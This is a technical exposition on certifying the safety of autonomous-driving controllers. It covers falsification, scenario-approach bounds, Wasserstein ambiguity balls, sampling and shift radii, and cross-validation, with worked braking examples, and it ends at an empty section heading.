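Falsification is a search for situations in which a fixed controller fails. An optimizer varies the situation δ to maximize f(θ, δ), and the search succeeds once f is positive. The search can use gradients, Bayesian optimization or a learned adversary. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) counts dense reinforcement learning among the methods that actively expose failures.

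A single failure refutes the claim that a controller is always safe, if the situation can occur and the simulator models it correctly. It doesn't refute the claim that the controller fails at most 5% of the time, since that failure may be as rare as one in a billion. To refute that claim, engineers would have to show that failures make up more than 5% of P. O'Kelly and colleagues object to plain falsification because it doesn't account for how likely a failure is. Their own method ranks the failures it finds by their likelihood under normal traffic, so engineers know which to fix first.

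A search that finds no failures does not give a failure probability either. All 10,000 runs of a search may be variations of one manoeuvre that makes up 1% of P, and the controller could fail in the other 99%. If 10,000 independent draws from P contain no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.14% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. An unsuccessful search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same search reliably finds failures in comparable controllers known to have them.

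When an optimizer guides the search, neither the number of failures found nor their absence gives the failure rate. If 40 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, we can't conclude that the failure rate is 4%, because the optimizer steered the later runs towards the earlier collisions. For the same reason, we can't add 200 failures found this way to 553 random scenarios and use N = 753. The theorem counts only the 553 random scenarios, for which the simple formula certifies 6.8% instead of the 5% it would certify for 753.

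### When a found failure can become a constraint

The engineers can add the failures they have found to the program, so that the next controller handles them, if they settle the list before drawing the scenarios. As with old episodes kept under drift, 753 new scenarios still certify 5% if each added constraint is convex and some controller satisfies all of them. The failures can come from accident reports, an engineer's imagination or a search against last year's controller. They need not be realistic, although an impossible situation may make the car brake more harshly than it needs to. The engineers must leave out situations in which no controller could avoid the collision, because these would make the program infeasible.

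If engineers search for failures of the controller that the scenarios produced, any constraint they add as a result depends on the scenario data. Suppose they compute θ₁ from 753 scenarios, find a failure of θ₁, add it as a constraint and solve again on the same scenarios to get θ₂. The new controller may fail in situations that θ₁ handled. The original certificate still holds for θ₁ but does not carry over to θ₂.

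The engineers can still certify θ₂ if the search uses nothing from the data except θ₁. They can apply Garatti and Campi's general theory to the pair (θ₁, θ₂), counting a scenario as handled only if both controllers are safe in it. Adding a handled scenario changes neither controller, because θ₁ stays the same and so the search finds the same failure. Adding any other scenario changes at least one of them. The order of the scenarios doesn't matter, so the pair meets all three conditions of the theory.

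At most five scenarios determine θ₁, and at most five more determine θ₂ once the found failure is included. With ten such scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the equation behind the earlier 6.2% bound gives a risk level of 5.1%, compared with about 3.1% for θ₁ alone. A second round of searching raises the level to 6.2%, and nine rounds raise it to about 12.9%. These levels assume the maximum number of scenarios, so the engineers can use a lower one if fewer turn out to determine the controllers.

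This argument requires the following:

- The search depends on the data only through the current controller. Any random numbers it uses are independent of the scenarios.
- The engineers fix the search method and the stopping rule in advance. Stopping when the search finds nothing is allowed, because that also depends only on the controllers.
- Each program has a solution, with a fixed rule for ties, and the found failures enter as convex constraints.

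The first condition rules out the common practice of searching for failures by modifying the most promising recorded episodes. A failure found this way may depend on any of the 753 recordings, so the count of ten no longer holds. The engineers can instead apply the same modifications to every recording, such as making the vehicle ahead brake 10% and 20% harder, and require safety in the original and all its variants. This changes only the safety requirement, which stays convex. Each recording is still one scenario, and 753 recordings are enough to certify that the car is safe in a new episode and all its variants at least 95% of the time.

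If new scenarios are easy to collect, drawing a fresh sample after the search is simpler than any of this, as it is after any other redesign. Every failure already found is then fixed before the new sample is drawn. When each scenario is a recorded drive, engineers may prefer to reuse the sample, which raises the certified risk level by about two percentage points for one round of searching and about three for two rounds.

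## Scenario guarantees over a Wasserstein ball

A program that requires safety in every recorded episode and in several variants of it also protects against a certain kind of distribution shift, in which the road produces slightly displaced copies of the sampled situations. Unlike total variation distance and the density ratio, the Wasserstein distance takes into account how similar two situations are. It pairs the situations of P with those of Q so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible:

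W(P, Q) = inf E[d(δ, δ′)].

Here d is the distance between two situations, and the infimum runs over all joint distributions in which δ has distribution P and δ′ has distribution Q.

Suppose that under P the initial gap is 20 metres in half of the episodes and 30 metres in the other half, while on the road, under Q, the gaps are 20.05 and 30.05 metres, also half each. Pairing each gap with its near neighbour gives the smallest average distance, so W is 0.05 metres. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because P and Q have no gap in common. Now suppose instead that the road has the same two gaps as P, but 60% of the episodes start at 20 metres. A tenth of the probability must then move 10 metres, so W is 1 metre, while the total variation distance is only 0.1. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits shifts that move many situations a little, and total variation suits shifts that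 move a few situations a long way.

A situation also includes speeds, grip and disturbances, so the engineers have to decide how many metres of gap a given change in speed or grip counts as. All distances below are in metres on that scale.

With a Wasserstein ball, certifying a stricter risk level under P is no longer enough. Suppose that under P the gap is uniform between 10 and 50 metres. One controller fails when the gap is below 10 metres and another when it is below 8 metres, so neither ever fails under P. If Q may lie up to 0.02 metres from P, the worst case shifts the shortest gaps below the failure limit. The first controller can then fail in 3.2% of episodes, but the second in only 0.9%. A guarantee therefore has to account for how far the sampled situations lie from the failures.

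### A neighbourhood around every scenario

Erdoğan and Iyengar did this in 2006 with a related measure, the Prohorov distance. It is the smallest number π for which one can pair the situations of P with those of Q so that partners lie more than π apart with probability at most π. The engineers draw scenarios from P, the centre of the ball, and enforce each constraint on a whole neighbourhood of its scenario:

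minimize c(θ) subject to f(θ, z) ≤ 0 for every z within π of δᵢ, for i = 1, …, N.

Like a whole run, a neighbourhood counts as one constraint, so the braking program still has at most five support constraints, and the ordinary theorem bounds the probability that a new situation from P has a failure within distance π. If a situation on the road leads to a failure, either its partner under P lies more than π away, which happens with probability at most π, or the partner has a failure within distance π. A controller certified at level ε − π therefore meets the 5% target for every Q in the ball. By the simple formula, this takes

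N ≥ (2/(ε − π)) (ln(1/β) + d).

Erdoğan and Iyengar's theorem predates the 2008 theorem and relies on looser bounds, but it has the same form. With enough scenarios, there is a high probability that the solution of the robust program satisfies the chance constraint for every distribution in the ball.

For π = 0.02, the engineers enforce safety within 2 centimetres of each scenario, certify at 0.03 and need 1,255 scenarios. At π = 0.05 no sample size is enough. Because π is both a distance and a probability, a Prohorov distance of 0.02 in metres does not become 2 in centimetres, as a Wasserstein distance would. It is often clearer to state the distance and the probability separately, for example by saying that all but 2% of situations move by at most half a metre. The argument above also works when the two numbers differ.

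*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) argues that the robust program is intractable, because each of its N constraints contains infinitely many, and proposes a tractable program instead. The robust program is intractable in general, but many control problems avoid this difficulty. If f is linear in the situation, a formula gives the worst point of each neighbourhood, and one tighter constraint replaces the infinitely many. If f changes by at most L metres for each metre of displacement, for every controller the program considers, the constraint f(θ, δᵢ) ≤ −Lπ is sufficient to satisfy them all.

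### Choosing how far to protect

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, derive a bound for the Wasserstein ball that lets engineers choose the neighbourhood size R, which can be any positive distance. Let ρ be an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, and let V_R(θ) be the probability that a situation drawn from P lies within distance R of one where θ fails.

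1. Since W(P, Q) is at most ρ, one can pair the situations of P and Q so that partners are on average at most ρ apart. (If no pairing attains the infimum exactly, one can come as close as one likes.)
2. By Markov's inequality, partners lie more than R apart with probability at most ρ/R.
3. If a road situation leads to a failure and its partner lies within R, the partner has a failure within distance R. This has probability at most V_R(θ).

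Adding the two probabilities gives

V_Q(θ) ≤ V_R(θ) + ρ/R.

Only V_R needs a statistical guarantee, and it is a violation probability under P. If the engineers enforce the requirement on the whole neighbourhood of radius R, the ordinary theorem applies. For the braking controller with ρ = 0.01 metres, the simple formula gives:

| Radius R | Risk from ρ/R | Level left for V_R | Scenarios N |
|---|---|---|---|
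| 0.2 m | 5% | 0 | No number suffices |
| 0.25 m | 4% | 0.01 | 3,764 |
| 0.4 m | 2.5% | 0.025 | 1,506 |
| 0.5 m | 2% | 0.03 | 1,255 |
| 1 m | 1% | 0.04 | 941 |
| 2 m | 0.5% | 0.045 | 837 |

R must exceed ρ/ε, here 0.2 metres, however many scenarios the engineers draw. Increasing R above that minimum reduces the number of scenarios needed but makes the car brake more harshly, because it must stay safe even if the gap is R shorter than in the scenario. Engineers who already have 753 scenarios can use the exact sum to certify that V_R is at most about 3.1%, so they need an R of about 0.53 metres.

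Yan, Parise and Bitar had used the first half of this argument in 2022, but only for designs that enforce safety on whole neighbourhoods. Campi and colleagues also certify designs that don't. Their program has to be convex, but it may break the requirement in some scenarios at a price, and it may protect each scenario with only a few chosen points around it, or none. Afterwards the engineers count the scenarios in which the finished controller fails somewhere within R, or in which one of the design points lies exactly on the safety limit. This count is the adversarial complexity s. With confidence 1 − β,

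V_Q(θ*) ≤ ε̄(s) + ρ/R for every Q within ρ of P,

where ε̄(s) comes from an equation much like the one behind the post-design certificates. The proof uses a similar device as well. It attaches to the decision a list of the scenarios with a failure within R, so that adding a scenario without one changes nothing. The result assumes that no controller has a positive probability of landing exactly on the safety limit in one of the design points. Since it covers all Q in the ball at once, Q may depend on the finished controller.

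Suppose the ordinary braking controller has five support constraints, and ten other scenarios have a failure within half a metre. The complexity is then 15, for which the equation gives 6.3%. Adding 2% for ρ/R brings the total to 8.3%, compared with about 5.1% for the controller the engineers designed with half-metre neighbourhoods. The ordinary controller's certificate is worse, but the engineers get it without solving a new program.

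As R grows, s tends to rise and ρ/R falls, and the value of R that best balances the two is hard to predict. As with a list of designs, the engineers can try h values of R and report the best result with confidence 1 − hβ, using a few more scenarios to make up for the lost confidence.

Using a single R makes the bound looser than necessary, because Markov's inequality is exact only if every situation either stays where it is or moves exactly R. In the earlier one-parameter problem, the requirement δ is uniform between 0 and 1 metre and the margin θ must be at least δ. With θ = 1 and ρ = 0.001, the worst Q in the ball makes the controller fail 4.5% of the time, while the best choice of R gives a bound of 6.3%. Knowing more about the shift tightens the bound. If ρ limits the root-mean-square displacement instead of the average, the added term falls from ρ/R to (ρ/R)², or from 2% to 0.04% at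 R = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01. If no situation moves farther than R, the term disappears. For the simulator that rounds gaps to the nearest 10 centimetres, it is therefore enough to protect each scenario within 5 centimetres.

### How close the bound comes

Campi and colleagues checked the bound on a geometric problem. They drew 500 points uniformly from a disk of radius 1 and computed their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. A failure is a new point outside the hull. With ρ = 0.001, 30 candidate values of R and 99.9% confidence, the best bound was 20.9%, at R = 0.023, and about 4.3 percentage points of it came from ρ/R.

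They then built two shifted distributions that used the whole budget. Moving the outermost ring of probability to the edge of the disk gave a failure rate of 7.2%. Many of those points already lay outside the hull, so moving them did not add failures. Moving only the points just inside the hull to just outside it gave 11.8%. With 2,000 points and ρ = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6%, and the same two shifts gave 2.6% and 3.7%. In both cases the bound was about 1.8 times the highest failure rate they constructed, which is close for a bound that must hold for every P and almost every sample.

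Their other test used measurements from NASA flights of a remotely piloted model aircraft close to a stall, and predicted a band for the lift coefficient from two angles of the aircraft. The training set was 1,350 points from 12 flights, and four other flights provided the shifted test data. The ordinary band missed 1.4% of unused points from the 12 flights and 1.9% of points from the other four. A robust band, which also had to contain 15 extra points around each training point, was 18% wider and missed only 0.3% of points from the other four flights. The upper bound on the chance of a miss somewhere in a point's neighbourhood was 12% for the ordinary band and 2.9% for the robust one.

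The experiment shows that a modest widening can compensate for a real shift, but four flights is a small sample, and the size of the neighbourhoods came from separate studies of how much flights differ. The 1,350 points are nearly independent only when treated as draws from those 12 flights, so the bound applies to the 12 flights and not to all the flights the aircraft might make.

### The parking-lot test

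*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies the ρ/R bound to a car park that stores electricity for nearby households in the batteries of parked vehicles. The manager plans 12 time steps ahead and can trade energy with a retailer. The plan fails if, at any step, departing cars take away more energy than it allows for or the stored energy exceeds the available capacity. A scenario is one whole sequence of departures and capacities.

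The researchers generated the scenarios from simple distributions, with N equal to 500, 1,000 and 2,000. For the robust design, they added six slightly perturbed versions of each scenario. They set ρ = 0.001 and tried 30 values of R between 0.003 and 0.25, so ρ/R ranged from 33% down to 0.4%. They split the total confidence parameter of 10⁻⁵ equally among the 30 values. To test the plans, they built 40 shifted distributions inside the ball, drew 10,000 samples from each, and averaged the 40 failure rates.

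The robust plan's failure rate stayed below its certified level at all three sample sizes. The ordinary plan, without the perturbed versions, failed much more often, and its failure rate exceeded the level certified for the robust plan at N = 2,000. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound for the ordinary plan would be higher.

The test is good evidence that the perturbed versions help, but weak evidence about how tight the bound is. The researchers perturbed the distribution in various ways and scaled the changes down to fit in the ball. They did not aim the shifts at the plan's weak points, unlike the second shift in the convex-hull example. Averaging over 40 distributions also hides the worst of them, while the certificate covers each one. The researchers expect the certified level to be conservative compared with such an average.

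Their general algorithm also runs in rounds, increasing N or the penalty for violated constraints until the certificate reaches a target. Each round is another design rule, so it needs its own share of the confidence parameter, as in any redesign. Dividing the parameter among the 30 radii covers only one round.

### A ball around the recorded sample

In the methods so far, the ball is centred on the unknown P, and the scenarios are drawn from P. Other work centres the ball on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N recorded situations probability 1/N. For example, *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros, 2018) requires the chance constraint to hold for every distribution close to the empirical one. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, and separately Weijun Xie, found an exact condition for this requirement to hold.

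Let dᵢ be the distance from the i-th sample to the nearest situation in which the controller fails, with the samples sorted so that d₁ is the smallest. A sample in which the controller already fails has distance zero. To cause as many failures as possible, the worst Q moves the samples nearest to the unsafe set into it, starting with the cheapest. Each sample carries probability 1/N, so moving the nearest εN samples costs their total distance divided by N. The failure rate stays at or below ε throughout the ball exactly when this cost is at least the radius:

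(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_εN)/N ≥ ρ.

With 100 samples and ε = 0.05, the five smallest distances matter. If they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, their sum is 1.5 metres, and the condition holds for any radius up to 1.5/100 = 0.015 metres. For a radius of 0.01 metres, the worst Q can move only the nearest four samples into failure, so the failure rate is at most 4%. The other 95 samples do not affect the certified radius as long as they lie at least half a metre from a failure.

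Dividing both sides by ε shows that the nearest 5% of the samples must lie on average at least ρ/ε from a failure, here 0.015/0.05 = 0.3 metres. The scenario bound requires R to be larger than the same ratio, but every scenario must then be protected to distance R or counted as an exception. The exact condition restricts only the average, so the sample at 0.5 metres can make up for the one at 0.1.

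When the system is nonlinear, each distance dᵢ is hard to compute because it requires a search for the nearest failure. The condition remains sufficient if the engineers replace each dᵢ with a smaller number. *Certified Safety Radii in Forecast-Error Space* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) does this for power grids. In that paper, a situation is a vector of errors in the forecasts of demand and renewable generation, and the decision is how much each generator produces. A forecast error leads to a failure if the grid's equations lose the intended solution, the grid violates a voltage or line limit, or small disturbances no longer die out.

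For each sample, the method proves that a ball of some radius rᵢ around it contains no failure, which avoids tracing this boundary. It adjusts the radii together with the generation plan. Since rᵢ never exceeds dᵢ, the guarantee stays valid and only becomes more conservative. If the engineers in the 100-sample example could prove only half of each distance, they would certify a radius of 0.0075 metres instead of 0.015. The proof also requires a stability condition that suits the grid model. Zhang and Chen's version assumes a lossless network with loads that draw fixed power.

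### Which ball to use

The radius around P has to cover only the shift from P to Q, because the number of scenarios accounts for the sampling error. The radius around the recorded sample must also cover that error, since the empirical distribution differs from P even without a shift. With this second ball, the engineers need no separate account of overfitting. The condition holds for every distribution in the ball, whatever procedure produced the controller, so they can redesign it on the same data as often as they like.

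| | Ball around P | Ball around the recorded sample |
|---|---|---|
| The radius must cover | The shift from P to Q | The shift and the sampling error |
| Source of the confidence | Number and complexity of the scenarios | Chance that the ball contains Q |
| Redesign on the same data | Uses up confidence | Free |
| What the engineers must check for each sample | Whether any failure lies within R | How far away the nearest failure is |
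| Program for linear requirements | Convex | Usually needs yes-or-no variables |

Sampling error can determine which method is more conservative. In the one-parameter problem, let ρ = 0.001 and ε = 0.05. If the engineers knew P, a margin of 0.995 metres would be enough for the whole ball. With 753 scenarios, β = 10⁻⁶ and R = 0.031, the scenario method sets the margin at 1.03 metres on average. A ball of radius 0.001 around the recorded sample also gives about 0.995 metres. But the empirical distribution of 753 samples typically lies about 0.011 metres from P, so a ball that small would usually not contain Q. Enlarging the radius to 0.0124 metres to allow for sampling error raises the margin to 1.22 metres, and 10⁻⁶ confidence would require more. The ball around the sample is less conservative than the scenario method only when there are enough data to make the sampling error small compared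 with the shift.

The computations differ as well. For a linear requirement, the scenario program with neighbourhoods remains convex, with 753 slightly tighter constraints. The exact condition for the recorded sample makes the set of acceptable controllers nonconvex, because it counts a failing sample as distance zero, however badly it fails. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann handle this with a mixed-integer program, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. If the engineers let failing samples count as negative distances, the set becomes convex again for a single linear requirement, but the resulting design is more cautious.

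The braking program does not fit the exact formulation of Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann. That formulation covers single requirements, but it covers several joint requirements only if the uncertain quantities do not multiply the decision variables. A braking episode has a requirement at each of its 30 steps, and the weights θ multiply uncertain sensor signals. The engineers would have to use an approximation or lower bounds for the distances. The scenario program requires only convexity in θ and a way to find or bound the worst point in each neighbourhood.

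Both methods become harder when a neural network or feedback on the car's own speed controls the brakes, because a small initial displacement can grow. If each step enlarges a difference by 5%, an initial difference of 0.1 metres becomes 0.43 metres after 30 steps. An upper bound L on this growth factor gives a valid lower bound on the distance to failure. If L = 4.3 and an episode ends with 1 metre more than the required margin, the controller cannot fail within about 0.23 metres of that episode. Such bounds are usually pessimistic for neural networks, since they must hold for the most sensitive situation.

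A search cannot replace the bound, because the certificate needs a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure and a search gives only an upper bound. If the search finds a failure 0.4 metres from a sample, the nearest one may be closer. The count s in the scenario method has the same problem. Campi and colleagues find the nearest failure exactly for linear prediction bands and suggest checking a fine grid of points when no exact method works. If the grid misses a small failure region and s comes out too low, the certificate is no longer valid.

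Engineers can fix the controller and describe its behavior without modeling the dynamics. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, record independent trajectories of an unknown system and fit a set, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, to the states at each time step. The fitting program is convex in the sets' parameters, no matter how nonlinear the system is. The method bounds the probability that a new trajectory leaves any of the sets, with an explicit extra term if the distribution of trajectories shifts within a Wasserstein ball. If the fitted sets for the braking controller stay clear of the vehicle ahead, the same bound applies to the controller's probability of failure.

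The ball now contains distributions of whole trajectories, which include the controller's reactions. A road surface that differs slightly from the sampled ones may change one controller's trajectories by centimetres and another's by metres. The engineers would therefore need to justify a new ρ for each controller.

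## Setting the radius of the ball

A ball around the recorded sample has to reach from the empirical distribution, written P̂_N here, to the deployment distribution Q. By the triangle inequality,

W(P̂_N, Q) ≤ W(P̂_N, P) + W(P, Q).

The sampling radius is an upper limit on W(P̂_N, P), and the shift radius, written ρ as before, is an upper limit on W(P, Q). More records reduce the sampling radius towards zero but leave the shift radius unchanged.

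A radius that covers only the sampling error gives no reliable protection against a shift. Suppose that in the one-parameter problem, where the requirement is uniform between 0 and 1 metre, every requirement on the road is 1 centimetre higher. With 753 records, P̂_N typically lies 0.011 metres from P. If the engineers double this distance, the radius is 0.023 metres and the ball will usually contain Q, but only because the sample is small. With 75,300 records, the same rule gives a radius of 0.0023 metres, and Q lies well outside the ball.

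### How fast a sample approaches its distribution

The usual sampling radius comes from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, applied their result to balls around a sample. Suppose that a situation consists of m numbers, with m other than 2, and that P has light tails, meaning that exp(‖δ‖ᵃ) has a finite average for some a > 1. Then for any r up to 1,

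Pr{W(P̂_N, P) ≥ r} ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ N r^max{m,2}),

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on m and the tails. Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives the radius

r_N = (ln(c₁/β)/(c₂N))^(1/max{m,2}).

The ball of this radius contains P with confidence 1 − β. When the dimension m is above 2, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2ᵐ times as many records, or 1,024 times in dimension 10. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that this rate is exact for a distribution whose intrinsic dimension is m.

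This is because turning the sample into P means moving probability from the records to all the places between them, and in many dimensions most places are far from every record. Suppose that P is uniform on a cube with sides of 1 metre. N balls of radius s can cover only a limited part of the cube's volume, which gives a lower bound on W(P̂_N, P) wherever the engineers place their points. The table gives this bound for 753 points. Its last row is for a braking episode described by the gap, two speeds, the grip and 30 disturbance steps.

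| Numbers per situation | Least distance from P | Clearance needed at ε = 0.05 | Records needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 m | 1.0 m | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 0.43 m | 8.5 m | 1,024 times as many |
| 34 | 1.21 m | 24 m | 17 billion times as many |

The clearance is the average distance from failure that the exact condition for such balls requires of the 5% of samples nearest to failure. The diagonal of the ten-dimensional cube is only 3.2 metres, so a controller could meet the required 8.5 metres only if its failures lay far outside anything P can produce. Higher confidence has little effect by comparison, since lowering β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ in ten dimensions increases r_N by at most 7%.

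Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves call the decisions this radius produces over-conservative. The constants make the ball so large that P lies outside it much less often than β allows, and the formula does not depend on the values in the records. They also point out that the worst-case average over the ball can exceed the true average even when the ball misses P.

### Smaller sampling radii

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, build on this last point. They require only that, for every loss in a class fixed beforehand, the worst-case average over the ball is at least the true average. The sampling error of an average is of order 1/√N in any dimension. Enlarging the ball by r raises the worst-case average by roughly r times the typical slope of the loss, so a radius of order 1/√N is enough.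 The theorem has the following conditions:

- The records are independent draws from P, and the possible situations form a bounded, closed and convex set, with P staying clear of its edge.
- The losses are bounded and twice differentiable, with common limits on their derivatives.
- The average squared slope of every loss in the class stays above one fixed positive number.
- The radius is less than about half of a critical radius. Beyond the critical radius, the worst-case average for some loss in the class is simply its largest possible value.

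A violation probability is the average of a loss that jumps from 0 to 1, so it does not meet the second condition. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if every situation lies exactly on the safety limit and the slightest displacement causes a failure, any positive radius allows a failure rate of 100%. The engineers could replace the jump with a smooth ramp that is never below it. But if a controller is safe by a wide margin in almost every episode, its ramp is flat almost everywhere, so the slope condition is hardest to meet for the safest controllers. Azizian and colleagues also analyse a regularized version that needs no slope condition, but it bounds the average of a blurred loss. In both versions the constants depend on the unknown P, so the theorems establish the rate but do not give a radius to put on a certificate.

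The same theorem shows how little a radius chosen only to cover sampling error protects against a shift. Let r_min be the smallest such radius. A ball of radius r then gives a valid bound for every Q within distance √(r(r − r_min)) of P, where the distance is of order 2, which averages squared displacements. If r equals r_min, the bound covers only P. With r_min = 0.03 and r = 0.05, it covers shifts of up to about 0.032.

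A radius of order 1/√N is also valid only for the problems in the class. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025) note in *Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* that the slow rate returns when many problems share the same uncertainty, as in a planner that solves a new problem at every time step, because the ball must then contain P itself. The same applies to braking engineers who want to redesign freely on the same records, unless they fix the whole class of controllers beforehand.

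The radius can also shrink faster when the parts of a situation are independent. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) introduces sets with a separate transport budget for each independent component. In the version that Chaouach and colleagues use, the centre of the set combines every recorded value of one component with every recorded value of the others. Suppose a situation has ten independent components, each uniform over 1 metre. With 753 records, each component's sample typically lies 0.011 metres from its distribution, so the combined centre lies within about 0.11 metres of P, compared with at least 0.43 metres for the raw sample. Halving the budgets requires only four times as many records. The components can also have different numbers of records, so the engineers could measure brake delays in a workshop and traffic on the road.

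The combined centre has 753¹⁰ points (about 6 × 10²⁸). Chaouach and colleagues derive solvable programs for several classes of problems, including chance constraints, and cluster the centre's points to keep these programs small. Clustering moves the centre, so the budgets may have to grow to keep the guarantee. The components must also be independent. Grip and radar error are not, because both depend on rain. Combining them as if they were independent would produce too few episodes with both poor grip and a large radar error, however many records the engineers have. The engineers can avoid this by treating grip and radar error as one two-dimensional component.

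### Where a shift radius can come from

These methods give no information about W(P, Q), so the engineers need evidence from the road, such as paired runs in the simulator and on a test track. The average distance between paired runs is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, which uses the pairing with the smallest average distance. Unpaired recordings are much less useful because sampling error can hide a small shift. Two samples of 753 situations from the same uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube have an average Wasserstein distance of at least 0.43 metres, so a shift of 1 centimetre would be undetectable.

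Rare large displacements make the average hard to estimate. If the radar misjudges the gap by 50 metres in one episode in 1,000, this adds 0.05 metres to ρ, and 200 pairs will probably contain no such episode. The engineers can avoid the average, because they use ρ/R only to bound the share of situations that move farther than R. If R is the largest displacement in 149 pairs, then with 95% confidence at most 2% of new situations move farther, and this 2% replaces ρ/R.

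Recordings from related places can also be used. Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources*, 2024) consider K sources, none of which has to match the target distribution Q. If Q lies within a known distance r_k of source k, they draw a ball around that source's records with radius r_k plus the sampling radius. Q then lies in all K balls with probability at least 1 − Σβ_k, where β_k is the confidence parameter of source k.

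The intersection can be much smaller than any one ball. Suppose that gaps in two countries have the same spread but average 20 metres in one and 21 metres in the other, and that a third country lies within 0.6 metres of each. Ignoring sampling error, its average gap must lie between 20.4 and 20.6 metres, while one source alone would leave a range 1.2 metres wide. Pooling the two sets of recordings would exaggerate the spread. If the engineers had claimed that the third country was within 0.4 metres of each, the balls would not meet, so at least one claim would be wrong. Data can refute the claimed distances in this way but cannot confirm them.

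Without the limits r_k, the recordings from other places do not help. If the engineers have a few records from the target and measure how far the other samples lie from them, the valid balls around those samples all contain the ball around the target's own records, so the intersection is just that ball. Rychener and colleagues show that prior beliefs about the distances can make the other data useful, even with no records from the target, but the guarantee then depends on those beliefs. Their guarantees concern average losses, and the problem becomes hard to solve exactly when both the number of sources and the number of dimensions grow.

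A controller can also enforce a radius. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a simple model of a vehicle whose real dynamics contain unknown terms. A fast inner controller predicts the vehicle's state, estimates the unknown terms from the difference between prediction and measurement, and corrects the command through a low-pass filter. Under limits on how fast the unknown terms can change and grow, a theorem guarantees that the real distribution of states stays within a known distance ρ_x of the model's. The planner adds a sampling radius ρ_z for obstacle positions and plans with a ball of radius ρ_x + ρ_z.

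Whenever the planner finds a solution, the probability of a collision at that time step is below the target, with high confidence. The guarantee does not cover the moments between time steps or cases where the planner finds no solution, and it assumes that the obstacles do not react to the vehicle. The unknown terms must also act through the same channel as the commands. An inner loop of this kind could compensate for worn brake pads, but not for a road too icy to transmit the braking force.

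In simulations with four reference paths and 100 runs on each, the vehicle failed in 8% to 86% of runs without the adaptive correction. With the correction, it failed once in 400 runs. Hakobyan and colleagues started from the certified radius and then tuned it to balance caution and performance, so the experiments do not test the certified radius itself. The planner also estimated the worst 5% of outcomes from 40 samples, so that estimate used only two of them.

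### Cross-validation and its price

When engineers have no such evidence, they often choose the radius by cross-validation. They split the records, use one part to design a controller for each candidate radius, and keep the radius whose controller performs best on the rest. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend this, or bootstrapping (redrawing records at random from the sample), over the formula for r_N. Both are sensible ways to improve performance on data like the past. But neither guarantees that the chosen ball contains P, and the held-out records come from the same source as the others. If all the recordings are from summer, cross-validation gives the radius that works best in summer, which may be zero.

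The engineers can recover a guarantee under P by splitting β among the radii they try, as with any list of designs. With ten radii, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, a controller has to pass 315 held-out episodes without a failure, compared with 270 for a single controller. The guarantee applies to the distribution of the held-out episodes, and the chosen radius does not indicate how far conditions on the road may differ from that distribution.

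Conformal calibration has a similar limit, because it controls one quantile of the outcomes and does not guarantee that P lies in the ball. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) converts the usual conformal correction into an equivalent distance, but warns that this distance is not generally a certified Wasserstein radius.

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses conformal calibration to set the radius from the errors in earlier cases. A predictive model supplies the centre of the ball, and the radius must cover both the model's error and the error from replacing its prediction with a finite list of scenarios. The method needs at least 19 cases for 95% confidence and 999,999 for a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶, and its guarantee holds on average over cases. In tests on inventory, portfolio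 and real financial data, the calibrated sets could improve reliability but did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions.

The same approach could in principle calibrate a shift radius. Each earlier case would be a city where the engineers know how far conditions on the road differed from their sample. The confidence would then depend on the number of cities, however many episodes each city supplies.

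### Units and scaling

A radius has no meaning until the designer has chosen how to measure distance between situations. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn allow any norm, and the choice determines which shifts fit within a given radius. If the engineers describe an episode by its gap in metres and its friction coefficient, and count one unit of each as the same distance, a ball of radius 0.5 includes a change in friction from 0.7 to 0.2, which turns a dry road into an icy one. If they write friction as a percentage, the same radius allows a change of only half a percentage point.

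Engineers can choose the scale by how much a change in conditions affects the safety margin. At 20 metres per second and a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 29 metres to stop. Driving 1 metre per second faster adds 3 metres, and losing 0.01 of friction adds 0.4 metres. At a coefficient of 0.2, losing 0.01 adds more than 5 metres, so no fixed conversion between friction and metres works on all roads. If the engineers describe grip by the stopping distance it implies, one metre of displacement reduces the margin by roughly one metre on any road.

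The norm also determines how displacements at different time steps combine. If each of 30 disturbance steps changes by 0.1, the episode moves by 3 in the norm that adds the changes, by 0.55 in the Euclidean norm and by 0.1 in the norm that takes the largest change. A ball of radius 0.1 in the largest-change norm allows all 30 steps to change by 0.1 in every episode. A ball of the same radius in the additive norm allows only a thirtieth of that change on average.

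### Reporting the largest certified radius

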